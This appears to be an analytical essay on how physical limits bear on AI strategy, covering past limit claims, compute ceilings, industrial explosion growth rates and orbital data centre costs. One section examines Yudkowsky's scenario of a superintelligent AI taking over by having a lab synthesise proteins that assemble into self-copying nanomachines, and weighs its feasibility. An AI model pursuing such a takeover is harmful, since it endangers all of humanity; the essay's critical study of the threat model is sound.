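| 1960s | Standard quantum limit | Circumvented | Assumed uncorrelated light |
| 1962, 2000 | Bremermann's and Lloyd's maximum computing speeds | Wrong as universal limits | Assumed a distinguishable state for each operation |
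| 1981 | Bekenstein bound on information | Untested | – |
| 1988 | Fisher's limit on parallel computing | Holds | – |
| c. 1995 | Noise will prevent long quantum computations | Wrong in principle | Overlooked error correction |
| 1998 | Margolus and Levitin's minimum time | Holds | – |
| After 1998 | Cosmic expansion puts most galaxies out of reach | Open | Depends on dark energy |
| 2000 | Krauss and Starkman: life cannot last for ever | Open | – |
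| 2017 | Computing before the universe cools wastes energy | Mostly wrong | Assumed entropy must go into background radiation |

Of these 18, five hold and have no known workaround, four hold but people have found workarounds, five were wrong as stated, and four are open or untested.

**Device-level limits**

| Date | Claim | Outcome | Cause of any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Newcomb: known materials cannot carry people far by air | Wrong | Enlarged one design at a fixed speed |
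| 1903 | Newcomb: a vacuum balloon is futile | Holds | – |
| c. 1910 | Pickering: 100 miles an hour takes 470 horsepower | Exceeded | Kept the aircraft's drag fixed |
| 1926 | Bickerton: no explosive can reach the Moon | Wrong | Made the propellant lift all of itself |
| 1933 | Rutherford: atomic power is moonshine | Wrong | Considered only known reactions |
| 1941 | Campbell: a Moon rocket needs a million tons per pound | Wrong | Chose a wasteful flight |
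| 1960s | Cutoff rate for sequential decoding | Circumvented | Other decoders avoid it |
| 1960–62 | Purcell and von Hoerner: nobody will reach the stars | Open | Considered only fast ships |
| 1971 | Hoeneisen and Mead's smallest transistor | Exceeded | Flat channel, higher voltage |
| Late 1970s | Light cannot print below 1.4 microns | Exceeded | Assumed existing lenses and resists |
| 1980s | Meindl's 0.2-micron channel | Exceeded | Conservative margins |
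| 1997 | 36 gigabits per square inch on disks | Exceeded | Assumed existing heads and flat bits |
| 1998 | Intel engineers' 0.10-micron gate | Exceeded | Assumed customers would accept little leakage |
| 1998 | Intel engineers' 0.25-volt threshold | Roughly holds | – |
| 2001 | Smalley: fingers too fat and sticky for chemistry | Wrong | Imagined one kind of tool |
| 2012 | 20 terabits per square inch on heated disks | Open | – |
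| 2022 | Cannell: the brain is near the practical limit | Disputed | Assumed particular wires and voltages |

Eleven of these 17 were wrong or have been exceeded. Two hold, engineers have circumvented one, and three are unsettled.

**Unproved mathematical conjectures**

| Date | Claim | Outcome | Cause of any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | P≠NP | Open | – |
| 1979 | The permanent has no fast algebraic method | Proved | – |
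| 1995 | Finding three numbers that sum to zero takes about n² steps | Refuted | Relied on failed searches |
| 1999 | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Refuted | Relied on failed searches |
| 2002 | Unique Games Conjecture | Proved | – |
| By 2010 | Finding all shortest routes takes about n³ steps | Refuted | Relied on failed searches |

Three of the six were false, two were true and one is open.

**Feasibility designs**

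| Date | Claim | Outcome | Cause of any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840s | Babbage's calculator | Worked in 1991 | – |
| 1903 | Tsiolkovsky's liquid-fuel space rocket | Worked | Overestimated exhaust speed |
| 1930s | British Moon ships | Unbuilt; Apollo used another design | Cost about 100 times too low |
| 1960 | Bussard's ramjet | Failed on analysis | Did not design the funnel |
| 1960 | Dyson's collectors around the Sun | Unbuilt | A solid shell would collapse |
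| 1968 | Dyson's bomb-driven starship | Unbuilt | – |
| 1973 | Bennett's reversible computer | Works in test circuits | – |
| 1979 | Dyson's endless thought | Fails if expansion keeps accelerating | New astronomical data |
| 1992 | Drexler's molecular factory | Unbuilt; basic steps work | – |
| 1996–97 | Error-corrected quantum computer | Principle works | – |
| 2013 | Armstrong and Sandberg's intergalactic probes | Unbuilt | Fission version ignored radioactive decay |
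| 2016 | Starshot's laser sail | Unbuilt | – |
| 2026 | DeBenedictis's superconducting power supply | Unbuilt | – |

Four of the 13 designs work, at least in principle or in small tests. Two have failed on paper, and seven remain unbuilt.

**Forecasts based on expert judgement**

| Date | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1901 | Wright: no flight for 50 years | Two years |
| 1939 | Fermi: 10% chance of a chain reaction | Worked in 1942 |
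| 1945 | Bush: no accurate 3,000-mile missile for many years | First flight after 12 years |
| 1997 | Hut: perhaps 100 years until computers win at Go | 19 years |
| c. 2000 | Extreme ultraviolet chipmaking by about 2007 | About 2019 |
| c. 2001 | 10-gigahertz processors within about a decade | Not reached |
| 2004 | 50 qubits by 2012 | Later that decade |
| 2004 | Molecular fabricator plausible within a decade | Unbuilt |
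| 2016 | 65% efficient gas plants by the early 2020s | 64.18% in 2024 |

Five of the nine forecasts were too early and two were too late. Fermi's and Bush's were too vague, or too few, to mark.

These tallies are not success rates, because nobody drew the cases at random. Most survive in textbooks, reviews and polemics because somebody found them instructive. The cases are also not independent. Five of the eleven failed device-level limits come from chips and disks, and AI refuted all three false conjectures in the same month. Betz's 1% error and Campbell's millionfold error also count the same in these tallies.

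The sorting is also biased in favour of law-based limits. Anyone classifying an old argument already knows whether it held up, and may be tempted to decide that a failed one was only about a particular device. Newcomb, for example, said his argument rested on "a law of nature", and taking him at his word would move it to the first table.

The causes of error are less sensitive to this problem. Sixteen limits in the first two tables were wrong or have been exceeded. The failures came from applying a law too widely, simplifying the physics, or holding fixed something that later engineers could change. Later scientists did not overturn the physical law behind any of the sixteen calculations.

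## How do these limits enter AI strategy?

People who study AI strategy use physical limits mainly to ask how far AI could improve once AI systems do most of the work of improving it. If better AI builds still better AI, progress may speed up sharply, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. In simple models, progress then goes to infinity, which is impossible with finite energy and matter, so researchers use physical limits to set a finite maximum.

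*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a "rough research note" by the AI strategy research group Forethought, estimates how much effective compute could still grow. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for the quality of the software that uses it. Forethought estimates that better software could raise it by about 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten), more efficient chips by 6, and more chips by 5, for a total of 23. Using all the Sun's output would add another 9, for a total of 32.

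### Chips and power

Forethought's chip calculation starts from the Landauer limit, under which a joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits at room temperature. An arithmetic operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it erases 8 bits. Forethought rounded this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. It put today's chips at about 10¹³ operations per joule, leaving room for efficiency to improve by a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

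The energy per erasure is well established, but the figure of ten erasures assumes a very unusual circuit. An ordinary multiplier for 8-bit numbers has more than 300 logic gates. If each gate erases one bit, the maximum falls by a factor of 30. If a fast and reliable switch also needs 30 times the Landauer limit, the maximum falls by another factor of 30, leaving only about 3.5 OOMs. Reversible circuits could raise the maximum, as Forethought notes.

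Forethought also cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that current types of chips could become about 200 times as efficient. This would limit device-level gains to roughly two orders of magnitude.

Forethought treated energy as the constraint on chip production. AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought assumed this share could rise a hundredfold. It also estimated that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases multiply to 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude. Forethought rounded both 6.5 and 5.5 down, which lowered the total by a factor of ten.

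The solar figure looks somewhat high. Damon Binder, a physicist who studies how fast an automated economy could grow, calculates in *The AI industrial explosion part 4* that panels covering all the world's land would supply about 6 million gigawatts of useful power, or about 330 times present consumption. Covering the oceans too, with the same output per unit of area, would raise the total to about 1,100 times.

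The further 9 OOMs are the ratio of the Sun's total output to the part that reaches the Earth. Astronomers have measured both, so the ratio is very reliable. But whether anyone could collect that output depends on designs like the Dyson swarm, which nobody has built, although companies have begun to propose data centres in orbit.

| Source of improvement | OOMs | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Software as efficient as the brain | 5 | Example from nature |
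| Software better than the brain | 4 to 10 | Expert judgement |
| Chips of the present kind | 2 | Device-level limit |
| Chips at the Landauer limit | 4 more | Law-based limit, with an assumed number of erasures |
| A larger share of electricity for AI | 2 | Judgement about the economy |
| Solar power on Earth | 3 | Energy conservation and measured sunlight |
| All the Sun's output | 9 more | Energy conservation for the maximum, an untested design for reaching it |

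### The software estimate

Forethought's figure for software is its largest and has the weakest basis in physics. The first 5 orders of magnitude come from a comparison with people. Forethought took a human lifetime of learning to involve about 10²⁴ operations. It projected that OpenAI would use 10²⁹ operations to train GPT-6, then a future model, by assuming that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If an operation in the model is as useful as one in the brain, the brain learns with 100,000 times less computation.

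A lifetime total of 10²⁴ operations corresponds to 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 30 years. Using Joe Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, the gap would be anywhere from 3 to 7 orders of magnitude. The gap also depends on how much computation is used to train GPT-6. If training took a hundredth of the projected amount, the gap would shrink from 5 orders of magnitude to 3.

The brain shows that efficient learning is physically possible, but Forethought has no such example for the remaining 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, an estimate it took from work by Davidson and Houlden. Its reasons are sensible, but none of them yields a number. People spend little of their lives in focused study, they could learn from better material, and they have to coordinate through language. Evolution also searched blindly for the brain's design.

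In the discussion under *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, an author explained that much of the estimate came from interviewing people about possible improvements beyond the brain, asking how large they guessed the gains would be, and having others review the results. The author called the part covering all improvements not listed elsewhere "especially ungrounded".

Adding 4 to 10 to the first 5 gives a range of 9 to 15, and Forethought took the midpoint, 12. That figure is an estimate, not a proven upper bound like Carnot's limit, because no known theorem gives the least computation needed to learn what a person knows. Computer scientists misjudged how fast 3-SAT could be solved, even though the problem has an exact definition. Nobody has defined "everything a capable AI should learn" nearly as precisely, and the true ceiling could be far from 12 in either direction.

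In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill discuss these limits before considering how such an explosion might affect the distribution of power. An explosion in software alone needs no new factories, so a single company might achieve it with the computers it already has. Whether that would give the company a dangerous advantage depends on its lead over its rivals, and a thousandfold lead (3 OOMs) might well be enough. Even the low end of Forethought's range is a million times larger than that. The argument about power therefore changes little whether the limits leave room for 9 OOMs of improvement or 15.

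### Why a ceiling does not set the pace

A total of 23 OOMs is about 76 doublings. If the software estimate is wrong by 3 OOMs, a factor of a thousand, the total changes by ten doublings. How much that matters depends on how long the last doublings take, which cannot be inferred from the ceiling.

Suppose that the first doubling of effective compute takes three months. The times below follow from different assumptions about the doublings after it:

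| Each doubling takes | First 66 doublings | Last ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 2.5 years | 14 hours |
| The same time | 16.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% more time than the one before | about 1,350 years | about 2,150 years |

The ceiling is the same in all three rows. If progress accelerates, an error of three orders of magnitude in the ceiling changes the date when progress reaches it by less than a day. If progress slows, the same error changes the date by two thousand years, but the ceiling has no practical importance by then because other things have held progress back for centuries. Forethought itself says that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches the limits.

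Researchers have tried to measure what sets the pace. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews estimates of how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, progress accelerates when this number is above 1 and slows when it is below. The best data come from computer chess, where the estimate is 0.83 (standard error 0.15). In computer vision and several other fields, the middle estimate is above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. This evidence is too limited for us to choose between the rows of the table, and we can't use physics to choose between them either.

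A limit affects the pace of progress when it is close, because improvement usually gets harder there, as it did for error-correcting codes near the Shannon limit. If AI had only one order of magnitude of improvement left, that would allow little more than three doublings, and an intelligence explosion would end very soon after it began.

### Google DeepMind's view

DeepMind considered whether physical limits should affect forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive, and concluded that the limits are too far away to do so. It cited Lloyd's laptop calculation, which suggests that computing power could not keep doubling every 18 months past 2250. It also cited Krauss and Starkman's limit on the total computation that any civilisation could perform in an expanding universe, which would stop the same trend after 600 years.

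These are among the loosest limits anyone has calculated, and Lloyd's is not a proven maximum. Forethought's limits are much tighter. If chips became twice as efficient every 18 months, they would use up Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude in about 32 years, and the 200-fold improvement available to present designs in less than 12. A forecaster who used only Lloyd's figure would expect two centuries of easy hardware progress, and would probably be wrong.

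DeepMind's conclusion is still reasonable for its own question. It was planning about five years ahead, to 2030, and relied on a study of nearer obstacles: electric power, chip supply, training data, and the time signals take to pass through a large neural network. The study found that none of these would necessarily prevent a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. DeepMind also mentions a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from doing a fifth of human cognitive work to nearly all of it with 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute. Software, chips and factories could together supply that increase without any of them getting near Forethought's limits.

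To predict when AI will match people, forecasters only need to know that the physical limits are far off, but they need at least a rough estimate of those limits to predict what happens in the decades afterwards.

### An economy of robots

Cheap AI labour might also let the physical economy copy itself, with robots building factories and more robots. Supporters of this idea call it an industrial explosion. They expect it to start later and go more slowly than an intelligence explosion, because building a factory takes longer than copying a program.

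*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates the speed of such an explosion using US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. If machines did all the work and owners reinvested everything, output could double about every year with no new technology. If owners reinvested half, it would double every 20 months. Growth would be slower at the start because few of the robots exist yet. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

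This estimate is based on existing factories and treats their methods as fixed. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder looked for a physical limit on faster methods. An economy cannot grow faster than its power supply can reproduce. If a solar panel takes ten days to generate the energy used to make it, the stock of panels can grow by at most a tenth a day, even if all their energy goes into making more, so it takes at least about a week to double.

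Binder then designed a solar power system to quickly generate as much energy as it took to make. The panels are plastic films that weigh about 100 grams per square metre and last one year instead of 25. Batteries based on iron ore store power for the night, and a power line carries it 1,000 kilometres. Making the system takes about 900,000 joules for each watt of average output, so it generates that energy in 10.4 days. If every material took only the minimum energy that thermodynamics permits, this time would be 3.4 days. After including the energy needed to build the factories and the delays in construction and supply, he got a shortest doubling time of 16 days for this design. His other designs gave doubling times between nine days and about three weeks, and somewhat longer with slow transport.

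This is only an upper bound on growth for the whole economy, since something other than energy may limit it. In Binder's model of present industry, the shortest possible doubling time is about seven months with factories running at full capacity. If energy were free, it would fall only to about five and a half months, because steel and machine tools would become the bottleneck. Binder expects that mining and smelting would not slow growth much, but says that robots and computer chips are harder to analyse from first principles because of their long supply chains.

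Some sceptics have used physical limits to argue against explosive growth. One of Vinding's arguments in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* is that many technologies cannot become orders of magnitude more efficient. Binder's figures support that premise. The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, and this has hardly changed in decades. But an economy can also grow by building more copies of the same plants. A limit on efficiency slows this kind of growth only if it makes the payback time long, and by Binder's calculation it does not.

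Waste heat limits how large the economy can get more than how fast it grows early on. In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani (2025) found that growth might continue on "a millennial timescale" before heat stopped it, though this estimate has large uncertainties. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would reach the limit much sooner. After six doublings, energy from fuels or reactors would add about 1% as much heat to the Earth as sunlight does, enough to warm it by more than half a degree. Solar power would add less heat, because panels use sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway.

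### Epoch AI's objection

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how hard it would be to develop particular machines. Some forecasters argue that growth could be very fast because fruit flies can double their numbers in days. Epoch AI accepts this as proof that physical things can double that quickly but calls it weak evidence about AI. Fruit flies also live on food that other organisms have made, and they don't need to produce steel or computer chips.

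Epoch AI does not rule out rapid growth. It wants researchers to pick a specific technology, state what they assume about the AI systems, and estimate the time or resources those systems would need. The only public example it could think of was Binder's work on solar power. It defends such exploratory engineering by citing Tsiolkovsky's rockets and Arthur C. Clarke's plan for three relay satellites above the equator, which was about 19 years early. It admits that it picked successes.

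Current robot production gives a less dramatic picture. *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds an average doubling time of about three years across all types of robot. Epoch AI expects output to stay near that trend until new factories open. The current supply of high-precision gear reducers, which humanoid robot makers depend on, would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is some 30 times current output, or about five doublings, and Epoch AI expects the supply to grow.

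A forum user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, thought his analyses showed that an industrial explosion is possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it is. This is fair, because both calculations start after AI can do all the work. They do not cover whether governments would allow such an explosion, and Binder's argument that some country always would is a political judgement.

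Strategy depends on the rough size of the doubling time. Binder points out that with yearly doubling, a country with a two-year lead would have four times its rival's output. With a doubling every 16 days, the leading country could go from generating as much power as the world does today to covering all the world's land with solar panels in under five months, leaving no land for a rival two years behind. Knowing the exact minimum energy for making aluminium would not change either conclusion.

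### Nanotechnology as a route to takeover

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long used molecular nanotechnology to illustrate how a superintelligent AI could defeat humanity with little warning. In his story, the AI designs proteins and emails their DNA sequences to a laboratory, which makes them. The proteins assemble into simple machines, which build better ones, and eventually "diamondoid bacteria". These tiny machines copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread on the wind, enter people's blood and all strike at a set time. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence might find something better.

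*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 essay by a computational physicist, compares the story with researchers' actual attempts to build with diamond. The Nanofactory Collaboration had planned to master the basic steps by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030. Its one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty, spent ten months on diamond, got only a few blurred images of the surface, and then switched to silicon. Meanwhile, simulations had shown that the proposed tools would fuse together if they touched. The essay's author guessed that nanofactories would take at least 60 more years at the current pace, if they ever worked.

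Part of this case is out of date, because the author cited the failure to place a single pair of atoms, and experiments in 2026 placed carbon on silicon. His main argument about AI is unaffected. A program can learn Go from a huge number of fast games, but a chemist has to order parts, prepare samples and work out what spoiled the last experiment. An AI that relied on human laboratories would work at their speed, and to use an automated laboratory instead, it would first have to get people to build one.

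A commenter replied that the relevant question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. The commenter gave about a 50% chance that they would produce some kind of powerful nanofactory, and about 5% that it would be made of diamond-like material. The essay's author thought it more than 95% likely that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria was possible, but doubted that even a million superintelligences would develop Drexler's kind of factory that fast. The two largely agreed about what physics permits but disagreed about how many experiments the work would take and how quickly an AI could run them.

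If development takes 1,000 experiments, each of which depends on the result of the last, it would take 19 years at one experiment a week and six weeks at one an hour. Faster thinking helps only by reducing the number of experiments or the time each one takes, and the limits from basic physics don't give either of those figures.

The takeover argument therefore doesn't depend on Drexler's exact numbers. If his factory took 100 times as long to copy itself, it would still double in under 12 days and could grow from a kilogram to a million tonnes in about a year, though people would have more time to notice. The argument's only physical assumption is that the limits on self-copying machines are well above what bacteria can do. Its claim that there would be no warning also depends on a short development time, and critics have good reason to ask for evidence of that.

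Epoch AI suggests a way to make progress on the question without predicting a superintelligence's ideas. If researchers could show that a billion AIs as good as the best human experts would develop nanotechnology within a few years, they could conclude that a billion smarter AIs could do it too. If the human-level AIs would probably fail, researchers would at least learn which obstacles the smarter ones had to overcome. A takeover might also not involve nanotechnology. The commenter thought that if nanotechnology took ten years or more to develop, AIs would probably have better ways to seize power.

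### Astronomical waste

Arguments about what is at stake also use physical limits. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy. He assumed that each of its 10¹³ stars could power computers performing 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. On these assumptions, 10³⁸ people could live there at a time, so each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ possible lives.

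Bostrom based his figure for each star on Drexler's nanotechnology, but it now looks modest. At Forethought's figure of 10¹³ operations per joule, today's chips running on the Sun's entire output could perform 4 × 10³⁹ operations a second, about 1/250 of what Bostrom assumed. The 200-fold improvement that Epoch AI expects from chips of the present kind would nearly close that gap. Chips at Forethought's Landauer figure would perform 10,000 times as many operations as Bostrom assumed. The assumptions that a civilization could collect the starlight and reach other stars are now much larger than the assumption about computers.

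Bostrom also made an estimate without simulated minds. Ten billion biological people around each star would make 10²³ in all, 10¹⁵ times fewer than his estimate with simulated minds. He said the numbers only needed to be huge, and his main conclusion does not depend on their exact size. He argued that reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If a settled supercluster lasts a billion years, one percentage point of risk is an expected loss of 1% of that time, or 10 million years, regardless of how many people live there at any moment.

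The comparison between safety and speed depends on little from physics except a future that lasts far longer than any delay people could cause. Critics have objected that settling other stars may be impossible, in which case there is much less to lose. This objection weakens the case for putting extinction risk ahead of present problems such as poverty, but it does not change the comparison between safety and speed, because a smaller future reduces the value of both. Ten billion people who never left the solar system but survived for a billion years would still amount to 10¹⁷ lives of a century each.

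Bostrom's title refers to the value lost through delay, but the reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now mostly use the phrase for the value lost by never expanding, or by expanding badly. The phrase usually has this later meaning in arguments about AI, where the fear is of losing the whole future rather than a few years of it.

The conclusion depends much more on ethics than on physics. It assumes that possible future people count as much as present ones, and that twice as many good lives are twice as good. Bostrom considers a rival view, that only people who exist now, or will exist whatever we do, matter morally. On that view, he says, speed matters as well as safety, because people alive today could benefit from advanced technology only if it arrived before they died.

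## What does the dispute over orbital data centres show?

Several companies want to run AI chips on satellites, where sunlight is nearly constant and there is no wait for a grid connection. The largest plan is SpaceX's Starmind. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites for it. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives their size as 70 to 75 metres and their altitude as 500 to 1,002 kilometres. SpaceX must have one satellite in orbit by November 2033 and all of them by November 2040, according to *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026). But Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* reports that SpaceX plans to launch the first in late 2027.

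Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) lists several rivals. Google has announced a similar project, Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 satellites, and the startup Starcloud has applied to launch 88,000. A Chinese constellation of 12 satellites has already run one of Alibaba's language models in orbit. Investors and regulators have to judge these plans before anyone has built a large orbital data centre, whereas nobody yet has to decide whether to pay for a Dyson swarm.

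### Can a satellite get rid of the heat?

A chip turns nearly all its electricity into heat. On Earth, air or water carries the heat away, but a satellite has to radiate it. Each square metre of surface radiates

εσT⁴

watts, where T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and ε is the emissivity, which is 1 for a perfect radiator. At 300 K (27 °C), a surface with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates 413 watts per square metre, so a panel with two exposed faces radiates about 830. Getting rid of a gigawatt therefore takes about 1.2 square kilometres of radiator. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, so generating the same gigawatt with 25% efficient solar panels takes about 2.9 square kilometres. The radiators are smaller than the solar panels that the satellites need anyway.

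Radiators also absorb some sunlight and some of the Earth's infrared radiation. Allowing for this, Forethought calculated that a panel at 20 °C would get rid of 633 watts per square metre. In the discussion under Parrack and finm's *Will we really put data centers in space?* (2026), a forum version of the analysis, a reader pointed out two mistakes in this calculation. White paint reflects sunlight but absorbs the Earth's infrared about as well as it emits its own, and both faces of the panel can receive that infrared. Correcting the mistakes lowered the figure to 522 watts and raised the panel area needed for a gigawatt from 1.6 to 1.9 square kilometres. Parrack estimated that this would add about 1% to the total cost.

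A simpler argument shows that heat does not make the project impossible. A satellite at a steady temperature has to radiate only the energy it absorbs, whether or not that energy passes through a chip first. A flat black plate that faces the Sun and radiates from both sides settles at about 331 K (58 °C), and heat from the Earth can raise that by up to about ten degrees. If engineers spread the chips across the back of the solar panels, the average temperature would be no higher than that. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes such a design, with the chips between the solar cells and the radiator. The chips would run hotter than the plate around them, and the connections between them would be longer than in an ordinary data centre.

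The physicist Douglas Natelson objected to orbital data centres in nanoscale views' *Data centers in space make no sense to me* (2026). He pointed out that the cold of space helps little because a vacuum is an excellent insulator. Even an ideal radiator at 1,000 K, which is hotter than he thinks realistic, would need hundreds to thousands of square metres to radiate tens of megawatts. This is correct, and a radiator at 300 K would need over 100 times the area. But the solar panels for ten megawatts would cover about 29,000 square metres, so the satellites would have to be enormous even if they needed no radiators. Natelson limited his claim to present and near-future technology, and his figures don't show that the project is physically impossible.

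### Two ways of counting the cost

Forethought's analysis, by Parrack and Fin Moorhouse, compares the cost of a gigawatt of AI computing on Earth and in orbit over five years. It assumes that the computing hardware costs $25.6 billion in either place and that satellites last five years without repair. It spreads the cost of buildings and power plants on the ground over 20 years.

| Scenario | Total ($ billion) | Excluding computing hardware ($ billion) |
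|---|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | 37.6 | 12.0 |
| Earth, with its own power and full battery backup | 42.5 | 16.9 |
| Earth, with its own solar and gas power | 36.8 | 11.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | 48.2 | 22.6 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | 35.0 | 9.4 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | 30.3 | 4.7 |

The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter hardware, so launch prices account for only part of the saving. All three prices depend on Starship, SpaceX's large new rocket. Forethought assumes that each Starship costs $90 million to build. If both stages fly ten times, each flight costs $9 million for the rocket and $5 million for operations. Carrying 150 tonnes would then cost $93 per kilogram, compared with about $1,500 today. Twenty-five flights would reduce this to $51.

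Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, took a different approach. Instead of forecasting a total, Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, derived a condition that any orbital data centre must meet to compete with one on the ground:

(L + B) × m + C ≤ E.

Here L is the cost of launching a kilogram, B the cost of building a kilogram of satellite, and m the satellite's mass per kilowatt of computing. C covers communications and operations, and E is the cost of power, cooling and buildings on Earth, at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. Both sides of the formula leave out the cost of the chips. For one megawatt, he calculated 16.9 tonnes of solar panels, 12.5 tonnes of radiators and 5 to 30 tonnes of everything else, or 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, launching and building a kilogram must together cost no more than $250 to $1,000, even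 if C is zero. SpaceX's list price for its Falcon 9 rocket is equivalent to $3,360 per kilogram for the launch alone.

The preprint is dated 1 May 2026, but Tomaswick (2026) covered it in November, under the headline *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*. The headline is misleading, because Turyshev calls these data centres "technically feasible spacecraft systems" and the obstacle is mostly cost. He thinks they could soon be useful for processing images from other satellites, or as an addition to communications satellites. He thinks they could compete in general computing only if they were light, cheap, long-lived and nearly always busy, and exchanged little data with the ground.

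Turyshev also gives a "physics floor" of 22.8 kilograms per kilowatt for solar panels and radiators. In the terms used for chips and disks, this is a device-level limit, because it assumes solar panels that produce 100 watts per kilogram and radiators that weigh 5 kilograms per square metre. With the best values in his table of present and projected technology, 165 watts per kilogram and 2 kilograms per square metre, the floor falls to about 12 kilograms per kilowatt. When SpaceX bought the AI company xAI in February 2026, Elon Musk published a calculation that assumed 100 kilowatts per tonne, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt, for the whole satellite. That would require better hardware than Turyshev considered, but it would not violate any law of physics.

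### Where the analyses disagree

Forethought and Turyshev hardly differ on total mass. In one of Forethought's scenarios, 1,095 Starship launches put about 4 gigawatts into orbit. At 150 tonnes a launch, that is 41 kilograms per kilowatt, almost the same as Turyshev's 40. They differ on other points:

| Point | Forethought | Turyshev | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | $50 to $250 per kilogram with a reusable Starship | $3,360 at today's list price | The number of flights per Starship, and the cost of repairs between them |
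| Radiators | 170 to 360 watts of heat per kilogram | 100 watts per kilogram | The full weight and output of a large radiator in orbit |
| Failures | 9% of computing power lost each year | 10% or 20% of satellites lost each year, as examples | Several years of records from a large number of chips in orbit |
| Bandwidth | Suits running models, not training them | Suits long calculations that need little data from Earth | The data that real workloads exchange, per kilowatt-hour |
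| Date | Competitive in three to five years if Starship stays on track | None given | The computing power in orbit by 2031 |

The launch price matters most, and there is already some new evidence about it. When Forethought published its analysis, SpaceX had not yet recovered a Starship upper stage for reuse. *Is Starmind Realistic?* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that Starship put satellites into orbit in September and that the launch tower caught a returning upper stage in November. Forethought's estimate now depends on how much work a recovered stage needs before it can fly again, because a stage that needs a new heat shield after each flight would not be cheap to reuse. Forethought's figures are also SpaceX's own costs, whereas Starcloud would have to pay whatever price SpaceX charged.

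Cheap launches alone would not be enough. If launch costs $100 per kilogram, Turyshev's condition leaves $150 to $900 per kilogram for building the satellite, whereas conventional satellites have often cost tens of thousands of dollars per kilogram. In the forum discussion, a reader who does related work doubted that Forethought's $4 billion per gigawatt would cover the propulsion, guidance, laser links, batteries and assembly of thousands of satellites. SpaceX already mass-produces satellites for its Starlink internet service, so its building costs would be better evidence than either estimate.

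The disagreement about radiators has less effect. Turyshev's radiator figure includes pipes, valves and protection against punctures, and his formula counts only one radiating face. Forethought's figure assumes light carbon-fibre panels that radiate from both sides, but nobody has used such panels in orbit at this scale. If Forethought is right, the mass of Turyshev's satellite would fall from 40 kilograms per kilowatt to between 31 and 35.

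Natelson's objections about radiation and repair are harder to answer by calculation. He notes that no graphics chips are built to withstand radiation, and that nobody could easily reach thousands of them in orbit. Forethought derived its failure rate of 9% a year from Meta's record of failures while training a model on the ground. At that rate, 38% of the computing power would be lost after five years, compared with 67% at 20% a year. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, August 2026) estimates that each megawatt would need about 400 robotic repairs and replacements a year, or about 1,100 a day for a gigawatt. The repair equipment would raise the mass to between 50 and 75 kilograms per kilowatt.

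On bandwidth, the two analyses favour different kinds of computing because they consider different links. Training spreads one calculation over many chips that constantly exchange data, and Forethought doubts that links between satellites could carry this data fast enough. Turyshev considers the link to the ground. A laser that sends 200 gigabits a second at its best averages only about 26, because clouds block it and the satellite is sometimes out of view. For a one-megawatt satellite, this allows about 15 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour. If answering a text question takes 0.3 watt-hours, a kilowatt-hour answers more than 3,000 questions, with over 4 megabytes available for each. That is plenty for text, though it might not be for video, so Turyshev's limit permits one of the main commercial uses of AI. Operators would still have to handle conversations on servers that keep moving, and *AstraLLM*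 (2026) proposes a way to distribute the conversations among them.

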